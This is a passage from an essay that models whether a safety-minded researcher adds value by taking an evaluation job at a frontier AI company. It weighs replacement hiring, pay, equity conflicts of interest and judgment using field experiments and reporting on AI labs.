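People worried about catastrophe are more likely than others to apply for safety jobs and may avoid capability jobs altogether. Some safety jobs also require knowledge that worried people are more likely to have. In Field's survey, 58% of the experts had never heard of scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) or had only heard the name. Of those who knew the concept well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. An employer that tests candidates on this subject may therefore hire people who are more worried, even if it never asks about their values.

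Some employers ask applicants about their motivation. In its 2025 job advertisements, Anthropic told applicants for many technical jobs that it was looking for people who care about the effects of their work on society, and asked them why they wanted to join. OpenAI often sought people who agreed with its charter, which commits the company to safe and broadly beneficial general AI. Google DeepMind described safety and ethics as its highest priority but listed mostly technical requirements. Meta's advertisements focused on degrees, publications and engineering experience, and xAI's on technical skill, initiative and hard work.

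Ines shouldn't read too much into these differences. A question about values will screen out some indifferent candidates, but others can see what the employer would like to hear and write it in the application. And someone can sincerely want AI to benefit everyone while thinking the best way to achieve this is to build it quickly.

Applicants may differ more between companies than the job advertisements do. When Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in November 2025, he discussed the objection that the company was already taking too much of the AI safety community's talent. He agreed this was a real concern, because having so many safety-minded people in one place could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticise Anthropic, and some might do more good at nonprofits, in government or at other AI companies.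 He went anyway because he thought Anthropic was a notably better place to do his particular work, on the character of its models, and he saw some benefit in having colleagues with a similar focus.

Because of this concentration, m depends on the company. If Ines turned down a safety job at Anthropic, the next candidate would probably be another safety-minded person, so her concern for safety would add little. A company that attracts few such people would be more likely to replace her with someone who doesn't share her concern. On this factor alone, she would do more good at the second company, though she might have less say there.

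Even at Anthropic, she shouldn't assume that everyone worries about the same thing. Carlsmith thought he was substantially more worried than the typical employee about AI systems escaping human control. He expected this to affect how much he emphasised that risk relative to others, such as authoritarian governments using AI to gain power. A replacement might push hard to limit a model's usefulness for surveillance but accept weak evidence that it follows instructions.

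### Whether high pay attracts people who care less

Frontier companies pay far more than most other employers that hire people to reduce AI risk. This may lower m by attracting applicants who mainly want the money. Economists have tested similar ideas in field experiments on recruitment for public services, with mixed results.

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring community development agents. The programme randomly offered 3,750 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 5,000 at others. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on an intelligence test and were at least as inclined towards public service as those at the lower wage.

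Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found the opposite in Uganda. A charity was recruiting village health promoters, a new job that people knew little about, and she varied what potential applicants heard about the likely earnings. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most public-spirited people, partly because a better-paid job seemed less useful to the community. The most socially motivated promoters also stayed longer and performed better.

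The third experiment varied career prospects instead of pay. Zambia's government was hiring for a new community health job in 48 districts. In half of them the recruitment posters emphasised career advancement, and in the other half they emphasised helping the community. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) found in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* that the career posters attracted less public-spirited applicants on average. But the difference was among the less able applicants, whom the government mostly didn't hire. The people hired through the career posters were more able than those hired through the community posters, and just as public-spirited. They made 29% more home visits, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

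None of these jobs is much like Ines's. A third more pay is small compared with the gap between a frontier company and a nonprofit, and general public spirit isn't the same as concern about AI. Deserranno's explanation depends on applicants not knowing what the job involves, but most candidates for a frontier company's evaluation team have a fair idea. The Zambian result is probably the most useful for estimating m, because it shows that the average applicant can be a misleading guide. The estimate depends on whether the ablest applicants care less, and high pay might attract able people who care as well as able people who don't.

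Carlsmith discussed proposals to pay safety staff much less than their colleagues so that they would have less money at stake in the company's success. He thought this would make the jobs less attractive to people who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, and that many strong AI researchers may be like this. Lower pay could leave an employer with applicants who care more about safety but are less able.

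Some kinds of pay, such as donation matching, appeal especially to altruists who plan to give away most of their money. According to one employee, Anthropic has matched early staff's donations of company shares at three to one, on up to half of their shares, and later staff's at one to one, on up to a quarter. Since the evidence points both ways, Ines should start by assuming that pay makes no difference to s, then check how much her answer would change if it did.

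### Putting the adjustments together

The adjustments are easiest to combine using odds. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 that a given researcher cares enough. If people who care are six times as likely as others to apply for the job, the odds among applicants are 6 to 9. If the employer is twice as likely to hire an applicant who cares as one who doesn't, the odds for the person hired are 12 to 9, so s is 12/21, or about 0.57. Multiplying by the 0.8 chance of following through gives an m of 0.46.

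The table does the same for four kinds of job. The multipliers are guesses, chosen to reflect the patterns above.

| Job | How much likelier people who care are to apply | How much likelier the employer is to hire them | m with a base rate of 10% | m with a base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety job, employer screens for concern | 6 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Safety job, employer doesn't screen | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
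| Capability job, employer screens for concern | 1 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Capability job, employer doesn't screen | 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

With the lower base rate and her other figures unchanged, Ines's decision term would be 0.51 in the first kind of job and 0.90 in the second. Pay matters less than she might fear. If high pay halved the odds in the first job, m would fall from 0.46 to 0.32, and if it raised them by half, m would rise to 0.53. The base rate matters about as much as pay. With her best alternative worth 0.5 a year, she needed m below 0.6, and a base rate of 20% would raise it to 0.6 in the first job.

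She has to avoid counting the same thing twice. If she starts from a base rate for people who already hold safety jobs, that figure includes the effect of who applies, so she shouldn't multiply by six again. If she knows the finalists, what she learns about each one should replace the general adjustments, since they have already applied and passed most of the screening.

Previous job-holders are a useful check because they show whom this employer hires and what those people do in the job. Suppose Ines finds out that three of the last four evaluators had at some point pressed for a delay that their managers didn't want. She could give her estimate of 0.46 the same weight as those four people, which makes the combined figure (0.46 × 4 + 3) ÷ 8, or about 0.6. If none of the four had done so, it would be 0.23.

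Four people are a small sample, and they may not resemble the next hire. The employer may have chosen them before concern about safety spread through the industry, or under a manager who has since left. An evaluator who never asked for a delay may never have seen a result that justified one. If the last person in the role resigned in protest, the employer might look for somebody more agreeable this time.

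### Assuming the worst or the best about the replacement

People who take a job out of concern can easily assume that their replacement would have none. Ines knows her own worries in detail but may know her rivals only from their CVs. If Coxon is right, many people in the industry are more frightened than they sound in public. If Ines sets m to zero when it is really 0.46, her decision term comes out at 1.2 instead of 0.51, more than twice the correct value. The mistake is smaller for capability jobs at companies that don't screen, where m may be close to zero.

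It is just as risky to assume that anyone with a safety job is concerned about catastrophe. Safety researchers in Field's survey did disagree much more strongly than other experts with the claim that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. But there were only about ten of them, mostly from a single AI safety fellowship, so their answers are weak evidence about an engineer who moves to an evaluation team because the problems are interesting. Some companies also use "safety" for work such as filtering abusive content, which people can do well without thinking about catastrophe. If Ines treated the job title as proof of concern, she would set s to 1 and conclude that her own motives add nothing.

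A candidate's past sacrifices are better evidence of what they care about than a job title or a statement of values. Ines could find out whether a rival has turned down better-paid work to study the risks, published a result that embarrassed an employer, or kept objecting after a manager made clear the discussion was over.

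## How much shared purpose and personal discretion change results

Even if Ines's replacement would care less about safety than she does, the company might act in much the same way. That depends on how much safety motivation changes people's choices (p_s − p_u) and how often the job-holder's choices stand (f). The worked example assumed 0.25 and 0.3 for these, without evidence. Researchers have studied similar questions among campaign workers, health workers, procurement officers and judges, and their results help narrow the range of plausible values.

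### Working for the other side

People choose where to work, so comparing committed employees with indifferent ones doesn't show how much motivation matters. Someone who joins a charity might have worked hard anywhere. Carpenter and Gong (2013) avoided this problem in *Motivating Agents* by assigning people to employers at random.

Carpenter and Gong ran their experiment at an American college during the 2012 presidential election. They first surveyed students about their politics. About two weeks later, 207 students came to a lab and spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing letters to the college's donors, without pay, which showed how fast each of them could work. They then had another 15 minutes to do the same with campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio. Carpenter and Gong randomly assigned each student to Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign, so about half worked for a candidate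 they opposed. Everyone received $20 for this part, and students in some sessions also earned $0.50 or $1 per letter.

Students working for their own side completed 15.6 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.1 completed by those working for the other side. Much of the difference came from students who didn't finish a single letter, who made up 35 of the 103 working for the other side but only one of the 104 working for their own. Among students who did some work, those who shared the campaign's purpose completed only about 19% more. Shared purpose therefore had a large effect on whether students did the task and a smaller one on how much they got done. Ines and Tom differ in a similar way, since both would run the same tests but only Ines would ask for two more weeks.

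The 72% figure probably overstates the difference between Ines and her replacement. Tom cares more about Friday's launch than about preventing a catastrophe, but he isn't opposed to preventing one. For a closer comparison, Carpenter and Gong used a survey question that let students share $100 with a campaign, and treated those who gave nothing as nearly indifferent. Compared with this group, students working for their own side completed 27% more letters, and the share who did any work was 17 percentage points higher. Students working for the other side completed 43% fewer letters, and the share who did any work was 28 points lower.

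These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because nobody can randomly assign how much students care. Students who kept the whole $100 may have been less generous in general, and so less willing to stuff envelopes for anyone. But a 27% gain is in line with earlier experiments that Carpenter and Gong review, which found gains of 10% to 32% when people's work benefited a charity or humanitarian project.

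Stronger support for a candidate didn't make people work harder for that candidate, perhaps because nearly all supporters were already working. But among students working for the other side, those who had given money to a candidate completed about 31% fewer letters than those who hadn't. This fits the earlier point that large differences in aims matter much more than small ones. If the other finalist for Ines's job is a little less worried than she is, the difference may not affect their work. A finalist who thinks warnings about catastrophe do harm could behave very differently from either of them.

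### What pay can replace

Paying for each letter helped much more when the students didn't share the campaign's purpose.

| Average letters completed | $20 only | $20 plus a payment per letter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working for their own side | 14.7 | 16.6 | 13% |
| Working for the other side | 6.3 | 11.8 | 86% |

The extra money made up most of the difference, but students who received it for working for the other side still did less work than supporters who were paid the flat $20.

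Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), had predicted that pay and motivation would replace each other in this way. In their model, an employee works on a project that either succeeds or fails. The employee's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs the employee e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. The employee may also value success for its own sake, by an amount θ. Leaving out the fixed wage, which doesn't affect effort, the employee chooses e to maximise:

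e(b + θ) − e²/2

The best choice is e = b + θ, so an extra unit of motivation has the same effect as an extra unit of bonus.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer and the employee has no attractive offers elsewhere. The employer does best with a bonus of (0.6 − θ)/2, where θ is the employee's own motivation. An indifferent employee, with θ at 0, gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. An employee with θ at 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. The second employee's motivation would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points if the bonus stayed the same, but the employer responds by cutting the bonus, so the rate rises by only 10 points.

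All this assumes that the employer can tell whether the project succeeded. An AI company can count and pay for the tests an evaluator runs and the reports they finish, but it can't easily tell whether the evaluator stopped looking for a dangerous ability a day too early. A missed danger might come to light a year later, or never. If the company can't tie a bonus to this kind of care, b is zero and the effort the evaluator puts into it depends entirely on their own motives, including professional pride.

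*Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan, 2023) describes an experiment in Pakistan, run with the government, that randomly assigned health workers in 710 communities to different treatments. Some received training meant to strengthen their sense of the organisation's mission, some could earn bonuses for home visits, and some got both. The bonuses increased home visits but didn't improve tasks that earned no bonus, while the training improved both. Workers who got the training and the bonuses together increased their home visits by less than those who got only the bonuses. The published version (Khan, 2025) reports that the training also improved children's health.

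If AI companies are similar, high pay would make Ines and an indifferent replacement more alike in their ordinary work, which would shrink the output term, but it would shrink p_s − p_u much less. A bonus for launching on time could even increase p_s − p_u by giving an indifferent evaluator another reason not to ask for a delay.

Khan's result also gives Ines a reason to be less sure that the replacement's motives would stay the same. Khan's experiment changed how existing staff worked, unlike the experiments on who applies for a job. A company that trained new evaluators well might get someone like Tom to take the risk more seriously, which would raise m.

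### The same officials under different presidents

Stuffing envelopes for 15 minutes is very different from a professional career. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) studied people with much more at stake. They matched US federal personnel records for 1997–2019 with voter registration data to identify the party affiliation of many officials. Then they examined about 1.1 million contracts handled by procurement officers, mainly to see whether the final cost exceeded the original price.

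Most of these officers keep their jobs when a new president takes office. A Democratic officer who worked under George W. Bush might still be buying the same services under Obama, so Spenkuch and colleagues could compare each officer's contracts under a president of their own party with those under other presidents. This separates motivation from competence better than comparing different people would.

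The average contract ran 18.6% over its original price. When officers weren't aligned with the president, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the original price, or roughly 6% of the average overrun. The effect was similar in the transitions from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump. It was concentrated in contracts worth at least $25,000, where officers tend to have more discretion. The difference was 1.8% of the original price for those contracts. For smaller contracts it was 0.4%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

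Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that officers got harder contracts under a president from the other party, or that good work did less for their careers. They think morale is the most likely explanation. In a large government survey, employees who were probably Democrats said they put in more effort and identified more with their organisation's mission under Democratic presidents. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers inferred people's politics from their department, sex and minority status. They describe this evidence as suggestive.

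Low morale under a leader one opposes is different from not caring about a risk. A Democratic officer under a Republican president presumably still doesn't want a cleaning contract to go over budget. Tom might have excellent morale, because he and the company both want to launch on Friday. If anything, Ines is more like the officer whose party lost the election. Besley and Ghatak warned that a change of leadership can demotivate staff who believed in the old mission. If frustration made Ines's ordinary work 1% less valuable, her output term would fall from 0.20 to about 0.19.

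The study is still a useful warning against expecting too much from motivation. The officers had careers, colleagues and routines that kept most of their work on track when they disliked the president. An indifferent evaluator would have similar reasons to do a respectable job, whereas the students could leave every envelope empty and still collect their $20.

### Whether values affect research findings

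A procurement officer mostly decides how to buy something, whereas an evaluator has to decide what the evidence shows. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) offers a closer comparison. It uses data from an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy, then analysed the same dataset to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes.

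According to an earlier version of the paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, the teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, whose results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Other participants gave lower scores to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

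However, Auspurg and Brüderl found in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that this association depends on a coding error, which in effect removed 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. Ines therefore shouldn't use the study to estimate p_s − p_u. But the criticism doesn't affect the range of the results, which shows how much researchers' choices can change the findings when nobody has fixed the method in advance. Two evaluators could also reach different conclusions from the same test results, whether or not their values explain why.

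### Separating the person from the institution

To learn how much one job-holder can change results, researchers have to separate the person's effect from the organisation's. A hospital might pay too much for gloves because its buyer is careless, or because it always pays late and its suppliers charge more as a result.

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used data on 16 million public purchases in Russia to separate the effects of procurement officials from those of the organisations they buy for. Russian officials often buy for several organisations, and organisations often use several officials. If a school's prices fall when it switches to a new official, and the same official also gets low prices for a hospital, the official is probably responsible. They found 65,000 such switches. When an organisation replaced an official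 from the worst quarter with one from the best quarter, the prices it paid fell by 18% on average. Prices showed no sign of falling before the switch.

These officials had to follow detailed rules. Suppliers bid in electronic auctions, the official couldn't see their names beforehand, and the lowest approved bid won. But officials still wrote the requirements and led the review of which suppliers met them. In one case, an orphanage needed winter boots, and the official disqualified a company because its application didn't give the height of the sole and heel. Another official might have asked the company for the missing measurement. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price.

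Best and colleagues attribute 21% of the variation in prices to individual officials, 26% to organisations and 39% to the two together. These percentages compare standard deviations, which measure how widely prices spread around their average. Researchers more often report shares of the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. By that measure, individual officials account for only about 4% of the variation, and officials and organisations together for about 15%. Even so, bringing the worst-performing quarter of officials up to the 75th percentile would save 4.6% of procurement spending, or about $4 billion a year.

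The 21% figure depends both on how much say officials have and on how much they differ from each other, so it is not an estimate of f. If every official made the same choices, officials would explain none of the variation in prices, even if nobody ever overruled them.

The officials may also differ mainly in skill. The more effective ones had more experience, specialised in fewer products and attracted more bidders, while measures of regional corruption predicted very little. The 18% difference between good and bad officials is much larger than the 1% that Spenkuch and colleagues found when the same officer's alignment changed. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different countries and outcomes, but it suggests that Ines shouldn't assume the decision term is larger than the output term if she and the replacement differ in competence.

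A new rule can also change how much individuals matter. In some years, Russia paid winning bidders 15% less if their goods came from abroad. Prices fell 12% on purchases by the least effective quarter of officials but only 0.7% on purchases by the most effective quarter, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

Courts offer a cleaner test, because some of them assign cases to judges more or less at random. If judges get similar defendants but one detains far more of them before trial than another, the difference comes from the judges. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) explains how economists use this method and applies it to pretrial detention. It also lists earlier studies of prison sentences, juvenile detention and public defenders. Patent applications can provide the same kind of test if the patent office doesn't match them to particular examiners.

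These studies mostly use differences between judges to measure how detention or prison affects people, so they don't provide a general figure for how much of the variation comes from individual judges. But the method could measure what Ines needs. Suppose one judge detains 40% of defendants and another detains 55%, including everyone the first would have detained. For 15 of every 100 defendants, the result then depends on which judge gets the case. If researchers compared judges who act on some motive with judges who don't, instead of comparing two individuals, the difference in results would equal f × (p_s − p_u), because it includes only the choices that stand.

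### Ranges for the estimate

The best starting point for p_s − p_u is probably the comparison between students working for their own side and nearly indifferent students. Those working for their own side were 17 percentage points more likely to do any work, so 0.15 is a reasonable middle value. If the replacement might actively oppose the safety team's goals, Ines could use a value as high as 0.30, since students were 33 points more likely to work for their own side than for the other.

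The evidence on federal officers suggests a lower value. Their contracts were about 1 percentage point more likely to run over budget when the officer wasn't aligned with the president. That is a difference in results, which officers only partly control. If officers' choices determined whether a contract ran over in one case in five, their behaviour would have to differ by 5 points to produce a 1-point difference in results, which would make p_s − p_u about 0.05. If Ines used 0.01 instead and then multiplied by f, she would count the limits on an officer's control twice.

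The evidence on f is weaker. In Russia, officials and organisations had roughly equal effects on prices, even though the officials ran the purchases themselves. Since an evaluator usually only makes recommendations, Ines would need a specific reason to set f above 0.5. It could easily be 0.1 if senior managers decide most of the important questions.

She can learn more from the company's own record by counting only the cases where managers initially disagreed with the team. Suppose managers followed eight of the team's last ten recommendations, but had already agreed with six of those eight. If they disagreed in the other four cases and gave way in two, 0.5 is a better estimate of f than 0.8.

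The table shows Ines's decision term for a safety job at a company that screens for concern, where m was 0.46. The other quantities are unchanged.

| p_s − p_u | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1.02 |

Her best alternative is worth 0.5 a year, so she needs a decision term of at least 0.3, which the middle values in the table only just reach. If p_s − p_u is 0.25, the job is better than the alternative as long as m is below 0.6, but at 0.15 the break-even value of m falls to about 0.47, almost exactly her estimate. At a company that doesn't screen for concern, where m was 0.20, the middle values give a decision term of 0.54, and the job is clearly better.

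All these ranges rely on analogy, because none of the studies covered AI safety work. The students and health workers showed their commitment by doing more of what the organisation wanted, while Ines would sometimes show hers by asking it to wait. Some of this difference is already in r, the chance that she acts on her concern, so she shouldn't also lower p_s because speaking up is unpleasant. The catastrophes an evaluator prevents also can't be counted, unlike the letters, visits and cost overruns that the researchers could count soon after the work was done.

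A company could try to measure the effect directly by assigning decisions to evaluators at random, as courts assign cases to judges, but it would need many decisions. With the original values of 0.25 and 0.3, results would differ by 7.5 percentage points between evaluators who act on safety motivation and those who don't. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference that small takes about 700 decisions from each group. At 20 decisions a year, that is 35 years of work for one evaluator in each group. A quicker method would be to give many evaluators the same ambiguous test results and see who recommends a delay. This could estimate p_s − p_u directly, although it wouldn't show how often a real manager would agree to wait.

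## Whether the hire's own concern will last and be well judged

So far Ines has estimated what the other finalists care about and how often the company follows its evaluators' advice, but she set her own r at 0.8 without checking it. A mistake in r changes the answer as much as an equal mistake in m, because the decision term depends on the difference between r and m.

The table uses the original example, with p_s − p_u at 0.25.

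| Chance that Ines acts on safety motivation (r) | Decision term if m = 0.3 | Decision term if m = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| 0.2 | −0.15 | −0.75 |

The break-even point is r = m. If r is 0.4 and m is 0.7, Ines's better ordinary work adds back only 0.2, so her total is −0.25 and she should turn the job down.

The table keeps m fixed while r falls, as if the job would wear down Ines but not her replacement. Many pressures would affect both. In the earlier estimate for a company that screens for concern, the replacement had a 0.57 chance of caring enough, and anyone who cared had a 0.8 chance of following through. If the job lowered the chance of following through to 0.4 for everyone, r would be 0.4, m would be 0.23, and Ines's decision term would fall from 0.51 to 0.26. Shared pressure therefore shrinks the benefit but can't make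 it negative. The benefit would be negative only if Ines's chance of following through were less than 57% of the chance for other worried people.

### Shares in the company

Frontier companies pay much of their staff's income in shares. When Anthropic listed on the stock exchange in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion at the listing price, or roughly $44 million each on average (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*). Ines would have much less. Employees held options to buy shares for $2.91 on average, when the listing price was $83 (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*), and a new hire can't expect that kind of profit.

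Even so, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* argues that nearly everyone whose job is to raise the alarm at an AI company could lose a huge sum by doing so, and that paying them in cash would avoid the conflict. One reply points out that shares have an advantage, because a warning is more convincing if the person giving it loses money as a result. But the reply concludes that this would justify paying evaluators in shares only if they were incorruptible, and that in practice companies should pay them in cash.

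The pressure depends on the decision. Suppose Ines has $2 million in shares and expects a two-week delay to lower the price by 0.1%. She would lose $2,000, which probably wouldn't influence her much. But if she withdrew the company's main product and the price halved, she would lose $1 million. So her r is probably lowest in the rare decisions that matter most, and she should use a lower figure when she estimates those separately.

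When Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, he thought this conflict was real, but he planned to accept the shares for the time being and give them up if his role or his view of the risks changed. The money would let him donate, support his family and choose later jobs more freely. He also noted that refusing shares wouldn't remove all the pressure, because someone can fear losing a cash salary too.

In the discussion that followed, another Anthropic employee reported that owning shares had almost no effect on their decisions. They had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and hadn't noticed any influence from their own finances. Others replied that people can't observe everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is weak evidence of not having one. One added that the risks are so hard to measure that even honourable people can talk themselves into the convenient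 answer. The employee accepted that outsiders might reasonably stay unconvinced, but thought friends, colleagues and a secure, prestigious job distorted people's views far more than shares did.

The employee had also made a legally binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity. This makes selfishness less of a worry, but the conflict remains, because a lower share price would leave less money for causes the employee cares about. The employee agreed, but argued that their own shares make little difference, because colleagues with much larger holdings would donate to similar causes. An altruist at the company would therefore want it to succeed even without owning any shares. If that is right, paying Ines in cash would help less than it seems to, and her altruism would be a reason to go easy on the company.

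### What doctors believe about their own bias

Nobody seems to have followed safety-motivated hires for several years to see how many still act on their concern. Researchers have studied conflicts of interest much more closely in medicine, where drug companies give doctors meals, samples and fees.

*Of principles and pens* surveyed 105 trainee hospital doctors about drug companies' promotions. 61% said that promotions didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other doctors were also unaffected, so at least 45% considered themselves exceptions. A review of similar studies, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, reports that doctors who received more gifts were more likely to believe that sales representatives didn't influence them.

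In *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians*, 56% of the public thought that restaurant meals from drug companies influenced doctors, compared with 11% of doctors. These surveys don't measure how much the meals changed prescribing, and the public may overestimate their influence as much as doctors underestimate it. But Ines can't learn much from feeling sure that shares wouldn't sway her, since she might feel equally sure if they did.

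*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* reviewed 21 studies that compared recommendations from people with and without financial conflicts. Favourable recommendations of a drug or device were 1.26 times as likely when there was a conflict, with a plausible range of 1.09 to 1.44. The conflict may not be the cause, because companies may prefer to pay experts who already like their products. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* points out that the range for clinical guidelines alone was 0.93 to 1.69, which is consistent with no effect.

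With p_s at 0.65, p_u at 0.4 and r at 0.8, Ines makes the less safe choice 40% of the time. If owning shares made that choice 1.26 times as likely, she would make it about 50% of the time, which is the same as lowering r to 0.38. The range of 1.09 to 1.44 corresponds to an r between 0.66 and 0.10. This is only an analogy, and her replacement would own shares too, so m would probably also fall. But it shows that r could drop from 0.8 to 0.4 without anyone being especially greedy.

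### Colleagues, public speech and influence

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against working at frontier companies because colleagues can change your mind for reasons you wouldn't endorse. The organisation thinks your views are unlikely to reverse completely, since staff at the leading companies take the risks at least somewhat seriously. It also notes that colleagues may have good arguments. But it cautions that employees who praise their company's work, though mostly honest, tend to have already believed in its decisions.

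Medical research gives weak evidence that exposure changes attitudes. At a hospital in Lima, 70% of doctors who had met drug representatives fewer than five times said free samples affect prescribing, against 29% of those who had met them more often, according to *Attitudes and Relationship between Physicians and the Pharmaceutical Industry*. The meetings may have made doctors less wary, or doctors who saw no harm in the meetings may have agreed to more of them. *Medical Students' Exposure to and Attitudes about the Pharmaceutical Industry* describes a national survey in which students with more exposure to drug marketing disapproved of it less. The correlation was only −0.155, so exposure accounted for about 2% of the variation in their attitudes.

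Not all colleagues at AI companies encourage complacency. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in November that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models were too unsafe to release. After Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. So someone can stay worried and say so publicly while keeping a senior job.

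But a company's culture can change as it hires. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture while growing to more than 5,000 people. Ines should find out what her team is like, because she would talk to them every day.

She could also stop acting on her concern without becoming any less afraid. Coxon told Mills, for an earlier *Scoop* (2026), that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. If Ines came to believe that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, she might decide that launching on Friday was the safer choice. She might be right, but if she applied the same argument to every launch, she would make the same recommendations as Tom.

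Limits on public speech make it harder for a concerned hire to act outside the company. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives until May 2024 to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. If Ines couldn't explain why she had resigned, outsiders would learn little from her resignation. Carlsmith settled his terms with Anthropic before he joined. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expected some informal pressure, and intended to treat being unable to write what he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

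Inside the company, Ines might keep quiet to protect her influence. 80,000 Hours advises employees to pick their battles, and thinks criticism is usually far more powerful from a high performer. The advice is sensible, but someone who keeps saving their influence for a more important dispute may never use it. If Ines stayed silent in half the cases where she would otherwise have acted, r would fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

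### MacAskill's reply to the corruption objection

MacAskill discussed a similar problem for people who take lucrative jobs so they can donate. They might spend years among wealthy colleagues with different morals, become more selfish and keep the money. He replied that they could announce their plans widely, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or sign a deed that legally binds them to give. He also suggested trying the job for a year or two to see how serious the risk is, because moving to a charity afterwards would be fairly easy.

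These remedies would help Ines less than they help a donor. Friends can check whether a donor has given the money. But people outside the company may never hear about an ambiguous test result, and Ines can't sign a deed that obliges her to investigate it properly. She would also learn less from a trial year, because the job might change the standards she judges it by. And leaving may get harder with time. 80,000 Hours notes that these companies often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some employees stay longer than they think they should.

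### Acting on concern with poor judgment

Lasting concern is useful only if Ines acts on it well, and a careful finalist who isn't worried could still make better choices.

Suppose another finalist, Priya, rarely thinks about catastrophe but hates releasing anything she hasn't tested properly. Five of 20 models have a serious problem. Ines would ask to delay four of those five, but also nine of the 15 that are fine. Priya would ask to delay three of the five and only one of the 15. If the company agreed to every request, Ines would catch one more problem than Priya but cause eight more needless delays. Someone who thinks the extra problem could lead to a catastrophe would happily accept those delays.

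But after nine false alarms, Ines's managers might stop taking her requests seriously. If they agreed to half of her requests and all of Priya's, Ines would catch two problems on average and Priya three. Priya would then be the better evaluator no matter how serious the problems were.

Ines could also weaken the case for caution elsewhere in the company. 80,000 Hours warns that people who argue badly about catastrophic risk can leave colleagues thinking the arguments themselves are unconvincing. The formula counts only Ines's own decisions, so it leaves out any harm she does to her colleagues' decisions. She might also worry about the wrong thing, for example by spending two weeks on pathogen tests when the more urgent problem is that someone could easily steal the model.

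Social pressure can also make people too worried. In the discussion about Carlsmith's move, one participant thought people should plan for the influence of those they spend the most time with, and that pessimists about AI should too. If all of Ines's friends expect a catastrophe, she may find a reassuring test result as hard to accept as her colleagues find an alarming one.

### The removal of Sam Altman

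People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board showed good judgment when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board's stated reason was a lack of candour, not a dispute about safety. 80,000 Hours recounts that employees threatened to leave, Altman regained control, and new directors replaced the board.

On one view, the directors acted rashly, because they used their greatest power without making sure that the staff would accept the result, and so lost their chance to influence anything the company did afterwards. But a board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it can't oversee the company properly, on safety or anything else, so waiting might have been worse. 80,000 Hours came to doubt that OpenAI's leadership or structure would reliably put safety first, because Altman seemed willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where the nonprofit's mission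 wouldn't have bound them.

The directors had the power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last, so formal authority doesn't guarantee a high f. The outcome doesn't settle the disagreement, because a good decision can still fail.

Ines would face a smaller version of the same choice if she considered confronting her managers publicly. Suppose she expects to add 0.75 a year for another four years, or 3 in total, and the confrontation would end her influence whether or not it worked. If it had a one-in-five chance of success, she should risk it only over a decision worth more than 15 ordinary ones. Some decisions about dangerous models would easily be worth that much. But if she overestimates the danger or her chance of success, she will give up four years of useful work for very little.

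### What Ines can check before she accepts

Ines's past behaviour is better evidence than her intentions. Coxon, for example, resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still had shares in OpenAI. Ines probably hasn't faced such an expensive choice, but she can list the times when she stood to lose something by speaking up and count how often she spoke up anyway.

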